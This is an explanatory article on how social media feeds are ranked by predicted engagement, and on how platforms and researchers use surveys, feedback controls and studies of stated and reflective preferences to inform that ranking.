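# Asking people what they want from social media feeds: surveys, regret, experience sampling and deliberation as inputs to ranking

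## How feeds are ranked and what a reflective preference is

A social media feed is the stream of posts and videos a person scrolls through on services such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok or X. Far more posts could appear in a feed than anyone could read. Facebook (2021) put the number at over 1,000 per user per day on average. Software called a recommender system chooses which ones to show and in what order. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement is any action a user takes on a post, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or spending time watching.

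Engagement is plentiful and easy to record, but it is a doubtful guide to what people want, since almost everyone has watched something to the end and wished they hadn't. For over a decade, platforms and academic researchers have therefore tried asking people. They have asked users about single posts, measured what users regret, sent people short questions during the day, let them describe the feed they would like, and convened groups to deliberate about what feeds should promote. Two problems recur in all of this work. Platforms and researchers have to use a few answers to score every post, and a careless answer may be no better a guide to what people want than a click.

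### The ranking pipeline

Ranking begins with gathering candidates. When someone opens Facebook, the system collects posts that their friends, groups and followed pages have shared since the last visit, along with older posts the person hasn't seen and posts on which friends have since started a conversation. X gathers candidates both from accounts the user follows and from a search across the whole platform, according to the description of its ranking code that X (2026) published in May. For that search, one model converts the user's history into a string of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts that match best. X removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts before scoring. Facebook also uses a lightweight model to cut its list to about 500 posts, which larger and slower neural networks then score. YouTube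 repeats the process for each viewer in each session, according to the marketing news site PPC Land's summary of a September 2026 interview with Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery.

Models then estimate how likely the viewer is to take each of a list of actions on each remaining post, based on factors such as the type of post, its age, the viewer's relationship to its author and what the viewer has done with similar posts. X's model estimates fifteen probabilities per post, including those of a reply, a repost, a click, a block and a report, but none of a survey answer. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says its feed ranking uses more than 100 prediction models, and one of them predicts a survey answer.

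A formula called the value function then turns the predictions into a single score. In its usual form it is a weighted sum:

V = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p₁ to pₖ are the predictions for one viewer and one post, and w₁ to wₖ are weights that the company chooses. X gives likes and reposts positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports negative ones. Facebook's engineers saw the linear form as an advantage because an action the viewer hardly ever takes has a probability near zero, so it barely affects the score. Cunningham and colleagues write that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Outsiders seldom see the weights, and X withheld them when it released its code in January 2026. Beaupré said that YouTube's weights differ between people, and even from moment to moment for the same person.

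Platforms then make some adjustments to the sorted list. X ranks an author's repeated posts lower. Facebook makes a final pass to keep several videos from appearing in a row, then adds advertisements and recommended posts from accounts the user may not follow.

### A small example

Suppose a viewer, Dana, has three short videos waiting: a street fight, a friend's new puppy, and an excerpt from a deep-sea documentary. All the numbers are fictional, though the weights for likes, comments and shares follow an illustrative formula by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, reproduced in *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026).

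| Video | Like (weight 1) | Comment (weight 3) | Share (weight 10) | Watch to the end (weight 4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street fight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 4.15 |
| Puppy | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 3.50 |
| Documentary | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 2.16 |

The street fight scores 1 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.80 = 4.15 and goes to the top, mostly because Dana will probably watch it to the end.

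The platform can also add a term for a survey answer. Another model, trained on answers from the few users it has surveyed, estimates the chance that Dana would call each video worth her time: 0.15 for the fight, 0.60 for the puppy and 0.80 for the documentary. With a weight of 4 on this term, the puppy moves to first with a score of 5.90, the documentary comes second with 5.36 and the fight drops to last with 4.75.

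If that weight is below about 1.4, the order of the three videos doesn't change, and the platform could truthfully say that it ranks by what people value even though Dana's feed looked the same. Between about 1.4 and 3.1, the puppy video moves above the fight video, but the documentary stays last. The documentary comes first only when the weight is above 6.7.

The other terms, such as a predicted like, forecast things Dana may actually do, whereas the new term estimates what she would say if the platform surveyed her about a post. The platform will ask her about very few posts, if any, but the term still affects the ranking, even for people who have never filled in a survey.

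Facebook began using surveys in ranking in August 2013. It surveyed thousands of people, used their answers to help train a model of post quality, and added the model's output to the score (Kacholia, 2013, *Showing More High Quality Content*). In December 2015 it started ranking viral posts lower if survey-takers did not want them (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, 2015, *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories*). In February 2016 it added a term like Dana's, which predicts the individual viewer's own rating (Zhang and Chen, 2016, *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*). It added predictions of whether a post was worth the viewer's time for links in May 2019 and for photos and videos that August (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019, *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*). Sources differ on when YouTube began using surveys. A spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw (2019,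 *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*) that the company changed its algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", with surveys among the measures. Reuters' *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (2017), carried by Arab News, reported that a satisfaction measure derived from a large user survey entered recommendations in January 2017. YouTube (2019) itself said only "a few years ago". The 2016 and 2017 dates may both be right, if YouTube added the survey measure some months into a broader change.

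### Engagement, surveys and controls

A predicted survey answer is one of several signals besides engagement that a platform can use to rank a feed. Cunningham and colleagues classified these signals after a daylong workshop. Its 18 participants represented seven major platforms, three universities and one institute, and they worked through a list of propositions about ranking. The paper's authors include staff of Pinterest and LinkedIn. Much of what the participants reported rests on their companies' unpublished experiments, which makes the paper unusually well informed but hard to check, though its authors list public evidence where they know of any.

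The paper separates categories that people often lump together. An item-level survey asks about one post, such as whether it was informative. A user-level survey asks about a session, a week or the platform as a whole. A user control is an always-available button or setting that changes what the feed shows, such as "see less like this", follow or block. Engagement is anything else users do to posts. The paper also includes quality metrics, which give a post the same score for every viewer, and retention, which is whether and how often people come back.

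Engagement, controls and surveys can be hard to tell apart. The workshop paper classes a "like" as engagement, even though pressing it can feel like an instruction to the feed, because other users can see a like and because a control acts directly on what appears. Both surveys and controls have used the phrases "see more" and "see less", but they yield different data even when the wording is the same. A platform shows a survey to a small random sample of users and posts, whereas a control is always on screen and collects responses only from people who choose to use it. YouTube lists satisfaction surveys and "Not interested" selections as separate inputs. A small fraction of users often accounts for most engagement, and people can game both engagement and controls. Surveys produce sparse data, but the platform decides whom to ask.

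User-level answers cannot enter the value function as directly as Dana's predicted answer did, because they can't be attributed to a single post. Companies can still use them to judge a change to the ranking, usually in an A/B test, which compares randomly chosen users who get the change with everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can optimize: company-wide goals, a team's results over six to twelve months, the decision to launch a feature after a week or two of testing, and the terms of the value function. A platform could therefore rank by predicted survey answers and still launch only changes that raise time spent.

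### Three senses of what a person wants

A revealed preference is a preference that an observer infers from a person's behavior. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that this inference fails because the same choice can come from different states of mind, and Brown applies the argument to feeds. Someone who skips one video and stops on the next for twelve seconds may enjoy videos like the second. Or the second may have caught their eye even though they have no preference between the two, would rather have had the first, or think both are a waste of time and want something else. They may have been hate-watching, or their spouse may have started talking. The log records twelve seconds in all six cases, but the viewer wants more of the same only in the first.

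Asking people what they want can separate these cases. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, however quickly they answer. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, treat stated preferences as proxies for what users would choose after careful consideration. This often overstates how considered the answers are. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) points out that ratings shift with the wording of the question, the rater's mood and the delay between watching and rating, so a rating is hardly a measure of a fixed preference.

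Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, reserve the term "reflective preferences" for those that emerge as people consider their goals, their values and how they want a feed to shape their time and attention. In their account, fast video feeds hinder this reflection because users who sense that something is off seldom pause to say what, and even people who open an app for a purpose soon lose sight of it. An older version of the idea is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. For example, a person who wants to keep scrolling can also want not to have that desire.

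A reflective preference is what a person would endorse after weighing it against their own aims, with relevant information and away from the pull of the moment. How close an answer comes to a reflective preference depends on how well it meets these three conditions, and many answers meet one but not another.

A man watches a video of a street fight to the end and then calls it a waste of time. A system trained on watch time would treat his viewing as a sign of strong interest. Participants in research by Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, described much the same experience on YouTube. The videos they had watched but did not want recommended included "guilty pleasures", clickbait and videos they had clicked on by accident. The man's judgment is well informed, since he has seen the whole video, and "waste" suggests that he is comparing it with other things he could have done.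 It is less clear that he has enough distance from the video, because the excitement has passed but embarrassment may have replaced it. His judgment of this video still deserves more weight than the fact that he watched it. We don't know whether he wants a feed with no fights at all, because he hasn't been asked.

A woman on a train sees a survey card in her feed and taps four stars in half a second. Her answer is by definition a stated preference, and it will be stored alongside answers that other people thought about. But she hardly had time to read the question, and she may have tapped just to clear the card. Nothing suggests that she stepped back from the feed or considered her aims, and what she knew about the video probably had little effect on her rating. Her answer is closer to a like than to a considered judgment, and a model trained on thousands of such answers will learn to predict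 quick taps.

Slower answers can also fail, because the viewer may be misinformed. Reuters reported that one version of YouTube's survey asked about videos from the past week, which gave viewers some time between watching and judging. A viewer might still say, sincerely and after thought, that a video calling the moon landing a hoax was among the best of the week. Cristos Goodrow, then vice president of engineering at YouTube, conceded to Reuters that "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". YouTube later said that on such topics it let human evaluators' assessments of accuracy and authority overrule satisfaction. That may well be good policy, but it substitutes the company's view of the facts for the viewer's, so the result is no longer simply the viewer's preference.

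A person who asks for documentaries and never watches them is a harder case. On one reading, the request is a reflective preference and the feed makes it hard to act on. Most of the 20 young Americans whom Kim and colleagues interviewed saw themselves this way. They wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources, and they blamed the ranking. The study left out four people who showed no such gap, so it doesn't measure how common the gap is. An experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, which Brown cites, gives stronger support because people acted on their stated wish by restricting their own use. Participants could set screen-time limits that were hard to override, and 78 percent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks without being paid to do so.

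On the other reading, the request for documentaries is a poor guide to what the person wants. They mentioned an admirable aim and left out a competing one, resting at eleven at night after a day's work. They were not using the feed when they asked, and may have forgotten what they use it for. Their scrolling cannot show which reading is right, because they skip the documentaries on both. It would help to tell them that they had skipped forty in a month and ask again. If they still want documentaries, perhaps fewer of them and on Sunday mornings, they are now asking with information they lacked before. If they drop the request, it was right to ignore it when ranking the feed.

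## What survey questions about single posts measure

Platforms can't hold that kind of conversation with every user. They mostly show one short question about one post, with a few answers to tap. The questions measure different judgments, though they can look interchangeable, so someone could sincerely rate the same video high on one and low on another.

### What each question asks people to judge

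Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, asked users of a large platform's video feed in 18 countries the first two questions in the table, and collected about 76,000 answers to the first and 59,000 to the second. They also asked how likely people were to return for similar posts, and the answers correlated with those to the other two questions. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe the question used on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe the two used in TikTok's feed, and Cunningham and colleagues quote the one Facebook used in 2022.

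| Question | What the viewer judges | Answers offered |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: "Was this video worth your time?" | Whether watching was a good use of time | Completely, Mostly, Somewhat, Barely, Not at all |
| Meta: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | How well the video fits the viewer's tastes | A great deal, A lot, A moderate amount, A little, Not at all |
| Kuaishou: "Are you satisfied with this video?" | The experience of watching so far | Satisfied, Dissatisfied, Uncertain |
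| TikTok: whether the viewer liked a recent video | Enjoyment | I like it, Neither like nor dislike it, I don't like it |
| Facebook: "Do you want to see more or less posts like this in Feed?" | What the future feed should contain | More or less |
| TikTok: whether a video is suitable for TikTok | Whether the video belongs on the platform | Options include "no" and "only for 18+" |

"Worth your time" comes closest to a reflective judgment, because it is the only wording here that refers to what people give up by watching. To answer it properly, they have to compare the video with something else they could have done, which means thinking about their own aims. But the question doesn't specify the alternative. Someone who compares the video with the previous one is more likely to say yes than someone who compares it with sleep, and the platform can't tell which comparison a person made.

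Asking whether a post matches someone's interests is a narrower question. The man who called the street fight a waste of time could truthfully say that it closely matched his interests. A documentary on a subject he had never thought about might match none of his interests and still be worth watching. In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta found that a good match depends on audio, production style, mood and motivation as well as topic. Only 48.3 percent of the videos that its earlier rules identified as matches were matches according to viewers. Survey answers can therefore correct a platform's picture of someone's tastes, but people don't endorse all of their tastes.

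Li and colleagues chose to ask about satisfaction because it is immediate. In their view, interest questions measure long-term tastes and value questions measure attitudes, but their model should predict how good this video is for this viewer right now. They draw on the theory of experienced utility, which holds that asking people directly about an experience is a good way to learn how they feel. That is a reasonable aim for a video app, but it deliberately gives viewers no time to reflect and leaves out their wider aims. TikTok's "I like it" is even closer to pressing the like button, except that other users can't see a survey answer. YouTube asks for a rating of one to five stars and, if the rating is low or high, asks why, for example whether the video was inspirational or meaningful. Giving a reason may make people think for a moment, but only after they have chosen the stars.

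The "more or less" question is about the future feed, which is what a ranking system has to decide, but the words "like this" are ambiguous. Meta pointed out in *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) that someone who asks for less after seeing a cousin's post about a new convertible may be tired of the cousin or tired of cars. Meta also saw people like a post and then ask for less of the same, perhaps because they had had enough of it. People who answer this question may be thinking about their aims, but they don't know what the system will treat as similar or what will replace the posts they see less of.

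Some questions ask people to describe a post. In April 2021, *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta) announced that Facebook would ask whether posts were inspirational. People had told the company that they wanted more uplifting posts because these motivated them outside Facebook. They may well want this on reflection, but the survey answer only labels the post, and a viewer can find a quotation about community inspiring without wanting ten more. Meta also predicts whether people will find a news article informative. This label has a further weakness, because readers who believe a false article will also feel informed by it.

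TikTok's suitability question measures what viewers think is fit for others more than what they want to see themselves. An adult can enjoy a video and still think it is only for adults. Anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" gets a second page with reasons to choose from, including that the video is sexually suggestive, hateful, violent or spammy. "Uninteresting" is also on the list, though that is not much of a reason to keep a video off a platform. TikTok uses predictions of these answers to rank each person's feed, so an adult's judgment about what is fit for others can change what that adult sees. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people may also answer at random, which rewording the question would not prevent.

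### How Facebook's program grew

In 2019, while adding "worth your time" predictions to its ranking, Facebook also surveyed people about the sources of posts. Sethuraman and colleagues reported that it asked people to list their closest friends, and to say how interested they were in a particular Page and how important a particular group was to them. These answers probably depend less on people's mood at the time than answers about single posts do, because people seldom judge a friendship by one post.

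In July 2020 Facebook began combining surveys with records of what people hid or reported to predict which posts they would rather not see. In 2021 Gupta announced that Facebook would ask people whether they wanted more or fewer posts about topics such as cooking, sports or politics. It would also look at posts with many angry reactions and ask people what kinds of posts they wanted to see less. Facebook would test a more prominent X in the corner of each post for hiding it and seeing fewer like it. The X reached all users that September, and Facebook added "Show more" and "Show less" in October 2022.

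Meta's accounts of how it uses the answers today are hard to reconcile. Its general description of feed ranking sorts its most-used prediction models into three groups by how well they identify valuable posts, and puts "worth your time" in the second. But *Facebook Feed AI system*, which Meta updated in June 2026, lists ten significant predictions, and "worth your time" isn't among them. Most are about whether people will scroll past, skip, click or interact. The closest to a survey answer is the chance that someone will click "Show more" when Facebook offers it. The list covers only some of the significant predictions, so Facebook may still use "worth your time", but it doesn't seem to be prominent.

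Meta says it uses survey answers to rank Reels, Facebook's short videos. Since at least January 2026, it has given a modest boost to videos it predicts will match the viewer's interests and has ranked poor matches lower. But the survey question is about interests, so a Reels feed could get better at matching them while people still thought it wasted their time.

### Wording and scales

Participants in a workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues had often found that people answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others. The same was true of "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Survey researchers have long used indirect questions of this kind because people are reluctant to admit some things about themselves. Someone who won't say that a post angered him may readily say that it would anger others. But the platform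 can't tell whether his answer describes his own reaction or a real belief about other people. If it is a mistaken belief about other people, a feed that acts on it serves nobody's preference.

Several workshop participants raised a different problem, which is that it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. They gave "worth your time" as an example of a question that sets a low bar. Most people will agree that a pleasant thirty-second video was worth thirty seconds, so their answers don't separate the somewhat worthwhile from the very worthwhile. Ranking depends most on that distinction, because the system has to choose among hundreds of acceptable posts.

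YouTube addressed this with a scale made mostly of superlatives. A 2018 version offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Someone who watches a pleasant video, a good one and one they will remember for years might give them four, five and five stars, but the superlative scale lets them separate all three as "good", "very good" and "absolutely outstanding". However, it doesn't distinguish a dull video from a revolting one, since both get "not good". TikTok prioritizes the low end instead. It trains its model to separate "I don't like it" from every other answer, so a video that people loved counts the same as one they felt indifferent about.

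On an older YouTube scale, people rated videos relative to other videos. The options, according to a Reuters story carried by Arab News, were "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" and "one of the worst". People can't sensibly call every video one of the best, so fewer ratings should cluster at the top of a scale like this. But the scale only compares videos with one another, so someone who regrets a whole week of videos could still rate one of them highly.

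Platforms often throw away some of the detail in survey answers. Meta reduces the five possible answers to its interest question to two before training its model. YouTube counts the time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" if the viewer gives it four or five stars. If most ratings are fours and fives, that cut-off separates bad videos from the rest but does little to pick out the best.

### When to ask

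Bakhshi and colleagues showed their questions immediately after a video, on a card with a playable thumbnail, so that people would answer while the experience and their emotional response were still fresh. This reduces memory errors but gives people no time to step back from their reaction. Gupta had presented Facebook's surveys in 2021 as a useful complement to likes and comments because they mostly took place outside the immediate reaction to a post, a reason that doesn't apply to a card shown as the video ends.

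Kuaishou asks even earlier, while the video is still playing. Its question appears at the bottom of the screen once the viewer has watched seven seconds or half of the video. Li and colleagues set this threshold so that answers would rest on a meaningful amount of viewing, but someone can still tap "Satisfied" before the video has reached its point. The threshold also leaves out videos that people swipe away after two seconds, which are probably among those they like least, so the answers are likely to make the feed look better than it is. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about both watched and skipped videos. But people who skipped a video may be judging little more than its opening frame.

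Li and colleagues checked whether survey answers were meaningful by comparing them with what the same people did on the same videos. People engaged less than usual when they tapped "Dissatisfied" and more when they tapped "Satisfied". This makes it unlikely that most answers were random. It is weaker evidence that the answers add information beyond engagement data, because a tap in the middle of a video and a swipe a few seconds later may express the same passing reaction. Surveys are most useful when answers and behavior disagree, and agreement on average is little help in judging those cases.

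YouTube asked about a video from the past week, which gave people more time before they judged it. By then the excitement has worn off, and people have some idea whether the video was useful to them. They may also have forgotten it, and the options Reuters listed don't include "I don't remember", which might have been the most informative answer. Asking straight afterward and asking a week later measure different things, and a platform that wants to know what people value on reflection has good reason to do both.

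### Surveys and buttons with the same words

Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less" options have served as both survey questions and feed controls. Meta, in *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), said it would show them periodically on posts and soon add them to each post's three-dot menu. In either place, tapping an option temporarily raises or lowers the ranking score of that post and others like it.

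Surveys and "see less" buttons can rank the same videos in opposite orders. Suppose that 1,000 people see each of two videos. The first disgusts 20 of them, and 10 press "see less". The second mildly bores 400, and 4 press it. The first video gets more presses, so it looks worse. But if the platform asked 100 randomly chosen viewers of each video whether they wanted to see less like it, and all of them answered, about 2 would say yes for the first and about 40 for the second. The results differ because people are more likely to press the button when they feel strongly, while the survey counts everyone who wants less, however mild the feeling.

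Real surveys fall short of random sampling because people can ignore them. On Kuaishou, fewer than 2 percent of those who see the question click on it. Platforms can also choose not to sample at random. In 2022 Meta was experimenting with showing the "Show more" and "Show less" prompt selectively, and planned to offer it when it would be most useful to the person scrolling.

Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of their users actively use any control other than following accounts. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a study of Kuaishou data, reports that about 29 percent of users gave negative feedback, such as "Do not recommend" or a report, on at least one video. This doesn't necessarily contradict the platforms, because a single press was enough to count and the sample's 27,000 users watched more than 1,000 videos each on average.

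People who don't use controls are not necessarily content with what they see. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72 percent of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 percent left the counts hidden when that was the default. Making controls easier to find also increases their use, and one platform at the workshop raised participation as much as tenfold with such techniques. Some people who do use controls are trying to influence what others see, for example by reporting a rival's posts. Some platforms therefore cap the effect of these signals, and others have considered scoring each user's trustworthiness.

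### Facebook's model of predicted dislikes

Negative feedback can improve a feed even though people rarely give it. A 2022 Facebook analysis, which Cunningham and colleagues summarize, found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. Facebook built a model called p(dislike), which drew on light negative feedback such as taps on the X, and used its predictions in ranking. Compared with a control group, survey results rose by 3.3 percent for whether a post was "worth your time," 3.9 percent for whether it helped people understand political issues, and 4.3 percent for whether it led to useful political discussions. The prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 percent.

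This is fairly good evidence that the X carries information about what people value, because Facebook changed the ranking with one kind of data and checked the result with another. A rise in "worth your time" answers would have been less surprising if Facebook had trained the model on those answers. However, the summary doesn't include margins of error or the length of the test. Facebook also measured the gains with quick survey answers, and "worth your time" is a low bar.

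A model like this can improve the average feed while doing little for the person who pressed a feedback button. Mozilla tested how such feedback affects the person who gives it by randomly assigning YouTube volunteers to five groups and giving them a "Stop Recommending" button. Each of four groups had a button that sent YouTube a different kind of feedback, and the fifth group's button sent none. The feedback had a small effect, which Mozilla judged inadequate to prevent unwanted recommendations.

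### Controls since 2025

Since then, platforms have added more controls. By March 2025 Facebook had renamed "Show more" and "Show less" as "Interested" and "Not interested", though its June 2026 description of the controls still uses the old names. With the new labels, users seem to be rating the post, whereas with the old ones they were requesting a change to the feed. The October 2025 Reels update included a "Not Interested" button, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). In December 2026 Instagram let American teenagers opt out of its algorithm under a settlement over social media harms, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*.

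Other new controls let people make requests in their own words, which avoids some of the guesswork about what "like this" means. In February 2026, Meta introduced a way to ask for more or less of something on Threads, such as posts about a live basketball game (*Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). In October, Facebook added a chatbot prompt for adding and removing interests (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026).

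Meta says it combines such instructions on Facebook with its existing signals. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the person does next. Someone who has spent two weeks reading about a friend's suspected illness may ask to see no more posts about it once the tests come back clear, but then stop scrolling at the next headline about a cure.

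## How feeds ranked by stated preferences differ from feeds ranked by engagement

Someone who asks for no more health stories and then stops at the next one seems to want two conflicting things. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modeled such a user mathematically as an impulsive self and a considered self who share control of one feed. They compare the user to a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl may be doing what the guest hoped to avoid, although refilling the salad would have been fine. In the model, a company that only wants its users to be happy can make the same mistake, because it sees what they do and has to guess what they want.

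### Why more time can mean less value

The user in the model watches videos one after another, and the impulsive self reacts to each one first. If the video appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self benefits from the videos until it has had enough, and after that it leaves at the first video that doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app at all, based on how visits tend to go.

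Four quantities determine how a visit turns out. The first is v, the average value of a video to the considered self while it is still interested, and the second is W, the value of spending the same time elsewhere. The third is q, the probability that the considered self wants another video after each one. The fourth is p, the probability that a video hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

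The considered self has had enough after 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and it gains v − W from each of them. The impulsive self then keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) videos on average. Each of these costs W, because the user gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Over the whole visit:

Net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

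If the net value would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The considered self wants five videos on average and gains 2 from each, so a visit with no impulsive viewing is worth 10. The table shows what happens if the company makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net value of the visit |
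|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Viewing almost triples while the value of a visit falls from 10 to 1. The user quits soon afterward, and until then the company sees only growth.

The company could also have reached nine videos by holding the considered self's interest for longer. With q at about 0.89 and p at zero, the user again watches nine videos on average, but the visit is worth 18 instead of 6. Because the viewing figures are identical, a company looking only at them has no reason to choose the better feed.

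Gripping videos may also be better ones, so moreishness isn't always bad for the user. If v = 3 + p, for example, the value of a visit peaks at about 11.5 when p is 0.55. A company that maximizes viewing would raise p to about 0.94, where the user watches almost 20 videos and gains nothing overall. Engagement can mislead even without impulsive viewing. Someone who wants to fix a tap may sit through a long series of instructional videos because the feed never offered the short one that would have been enough.

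Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing value if no posts are very moreish and all are about equally valuable. They suggest using surveys to find out whether a platform meets these conditions. If changes that lengthen visits tend to lower survey scores, the company should rely less on engagement.

The model assumes that people's real preferences are the ones they hold on reflection. Someone who thinks a tired person is entitled to spend an hour watching street fights could accept every equation and still object to calling that hour a loss. The equations also can't be used to work out how much seeing one real post makes people want to see more, which requires data from real feeds.

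### The tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected such data on Twitter in February 2023, a few months before it became X. They recruited 806 American adults through a website for paid online tasks, all of whom said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had selected for each person, while a cover on the screen hid them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They needed this chronological timeline for comparison because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

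Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether it was about a political or social issue. If it was, they also rated its political leaning and said whether the author was hostile to the other side. Finally, they answered "Yes", "Indifferent" or "No" to whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it when they used Twitter. In an earlier version under the same title, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report that participants received $10 for the survey, which took about half an hour, and could take it up to four times. They report that 1,730 responses passed the attention checks.

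These answers are closer to reflective preferences than answers tapped on a card in the feed, because people had the tweet in front of them instead of scrolling, and the other questions made them think about its effect on them. But they were judging about twenty tweets in a row for money, and nobody asked them to consider their own aims.

The table compares the algorithm's timeline with the chronological one. It gives the differences in standard deviations, which here measure how much chronological timelines vary from person to person.

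| What participants rated | Difference under the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

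Anger rose most under the algorithm, especially in political tweets. About 8.5 percent of the tweets in the chronological timelines were hostile to the other side, and the algorithm raised that share by about three percentage points.

People said they wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than chronological ones. On a scale from −1 for "No" to 1 for "Yes", the algorithm's tweets averaged 0.53 and the chronological ones 0.51. For political tweets the averages were 0.47 and 0.52, so people liked the algorithm's selection slightly less, though they still wanted most of it. The algorithm has a much larger effect on how many tweets people see. In a long-running Twitter experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, users with a chronological feed saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day.

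The participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and 56 percent were Democrats, compared with 43 percent of the Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. The study also provides little evidence about long-term effects. For example, people may follow accounts because the algorithm once showed them, in which case the algorithm would also have shaped the chronological timeline.

### Ranking the same tweets by what people said

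In an analysis they had not registered in advance, Milli and colleagues built a third timeline for each person. They took the roughly twenty tweets the person had rated, scored each one 1, 0 or −1 for "Yes", "Indifferent" or "No", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. Compared with the algorithm's timeline, this one contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness, and its tweets were less partisan and less hostile. The results were broadly similar when GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, rated the tweets, which suggests that they didn't arise simply because people called the tweets they disliked angry.

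The researchers had an advantage over any platform because they had a real answer for every tweet. But they could only choose ten tweets out of about twenty, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked, while a platform with a thousand candidate posts could be much more selective. Ties also limited the new ranking. An average answer of about 0.5 means that at least half the tweets got a "Yes", so for many people the new timeline must have been close to a random draw from the tweets they had said yes to. It differed from the algorithm's timeline mainly in what it left out.

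### Feeds that people arranged themselves

Kim and colleagues asked young Americans to judge posts against one another, which forces choices that separate yes-or-no questions don't. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. They engaged about as much with low-quality sources as with high-quality ones, but gave significantly more coins to the high-quality ones.

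In an interview a few days later, each participant chose one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. They arranged a feed for that user from 15 real Facebook posts and could leave posts out. The researchers compared these feeds with an engagement feed, which ranked the same posts by how much engagement each had received on Facebook.

They measured the resemblance with rank-biased overlap, which compares two lists at every depth. At depth 1 it checks whether the top posts are the same, at depth 2 it takes the share of the top two posts that the lists have in common, and so on. It then averages these shares, with the most weight on the top of the list:

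RBO = (1 − r)(A₁ + rA₂ + r²A₃ + …)

Here A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the shares at depths 1, 2 and 3, and r is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weights shrink. Suppose the engagement feed starts with a conspiracy theory, a partisan meme and a science story. Swapping the meme and the science story gives shares of 1, ½ and 1. Swapping the conspiracy theory and the science story gives 0, ½ and 1, so that feed scores lower.

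Kim and colleagues also generated random feeds from the 15 posts. Participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than the random ones did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The resemblance would have been about the same if participants had ignored whatever made posts popular, so they were moving popular posts down or removing them.

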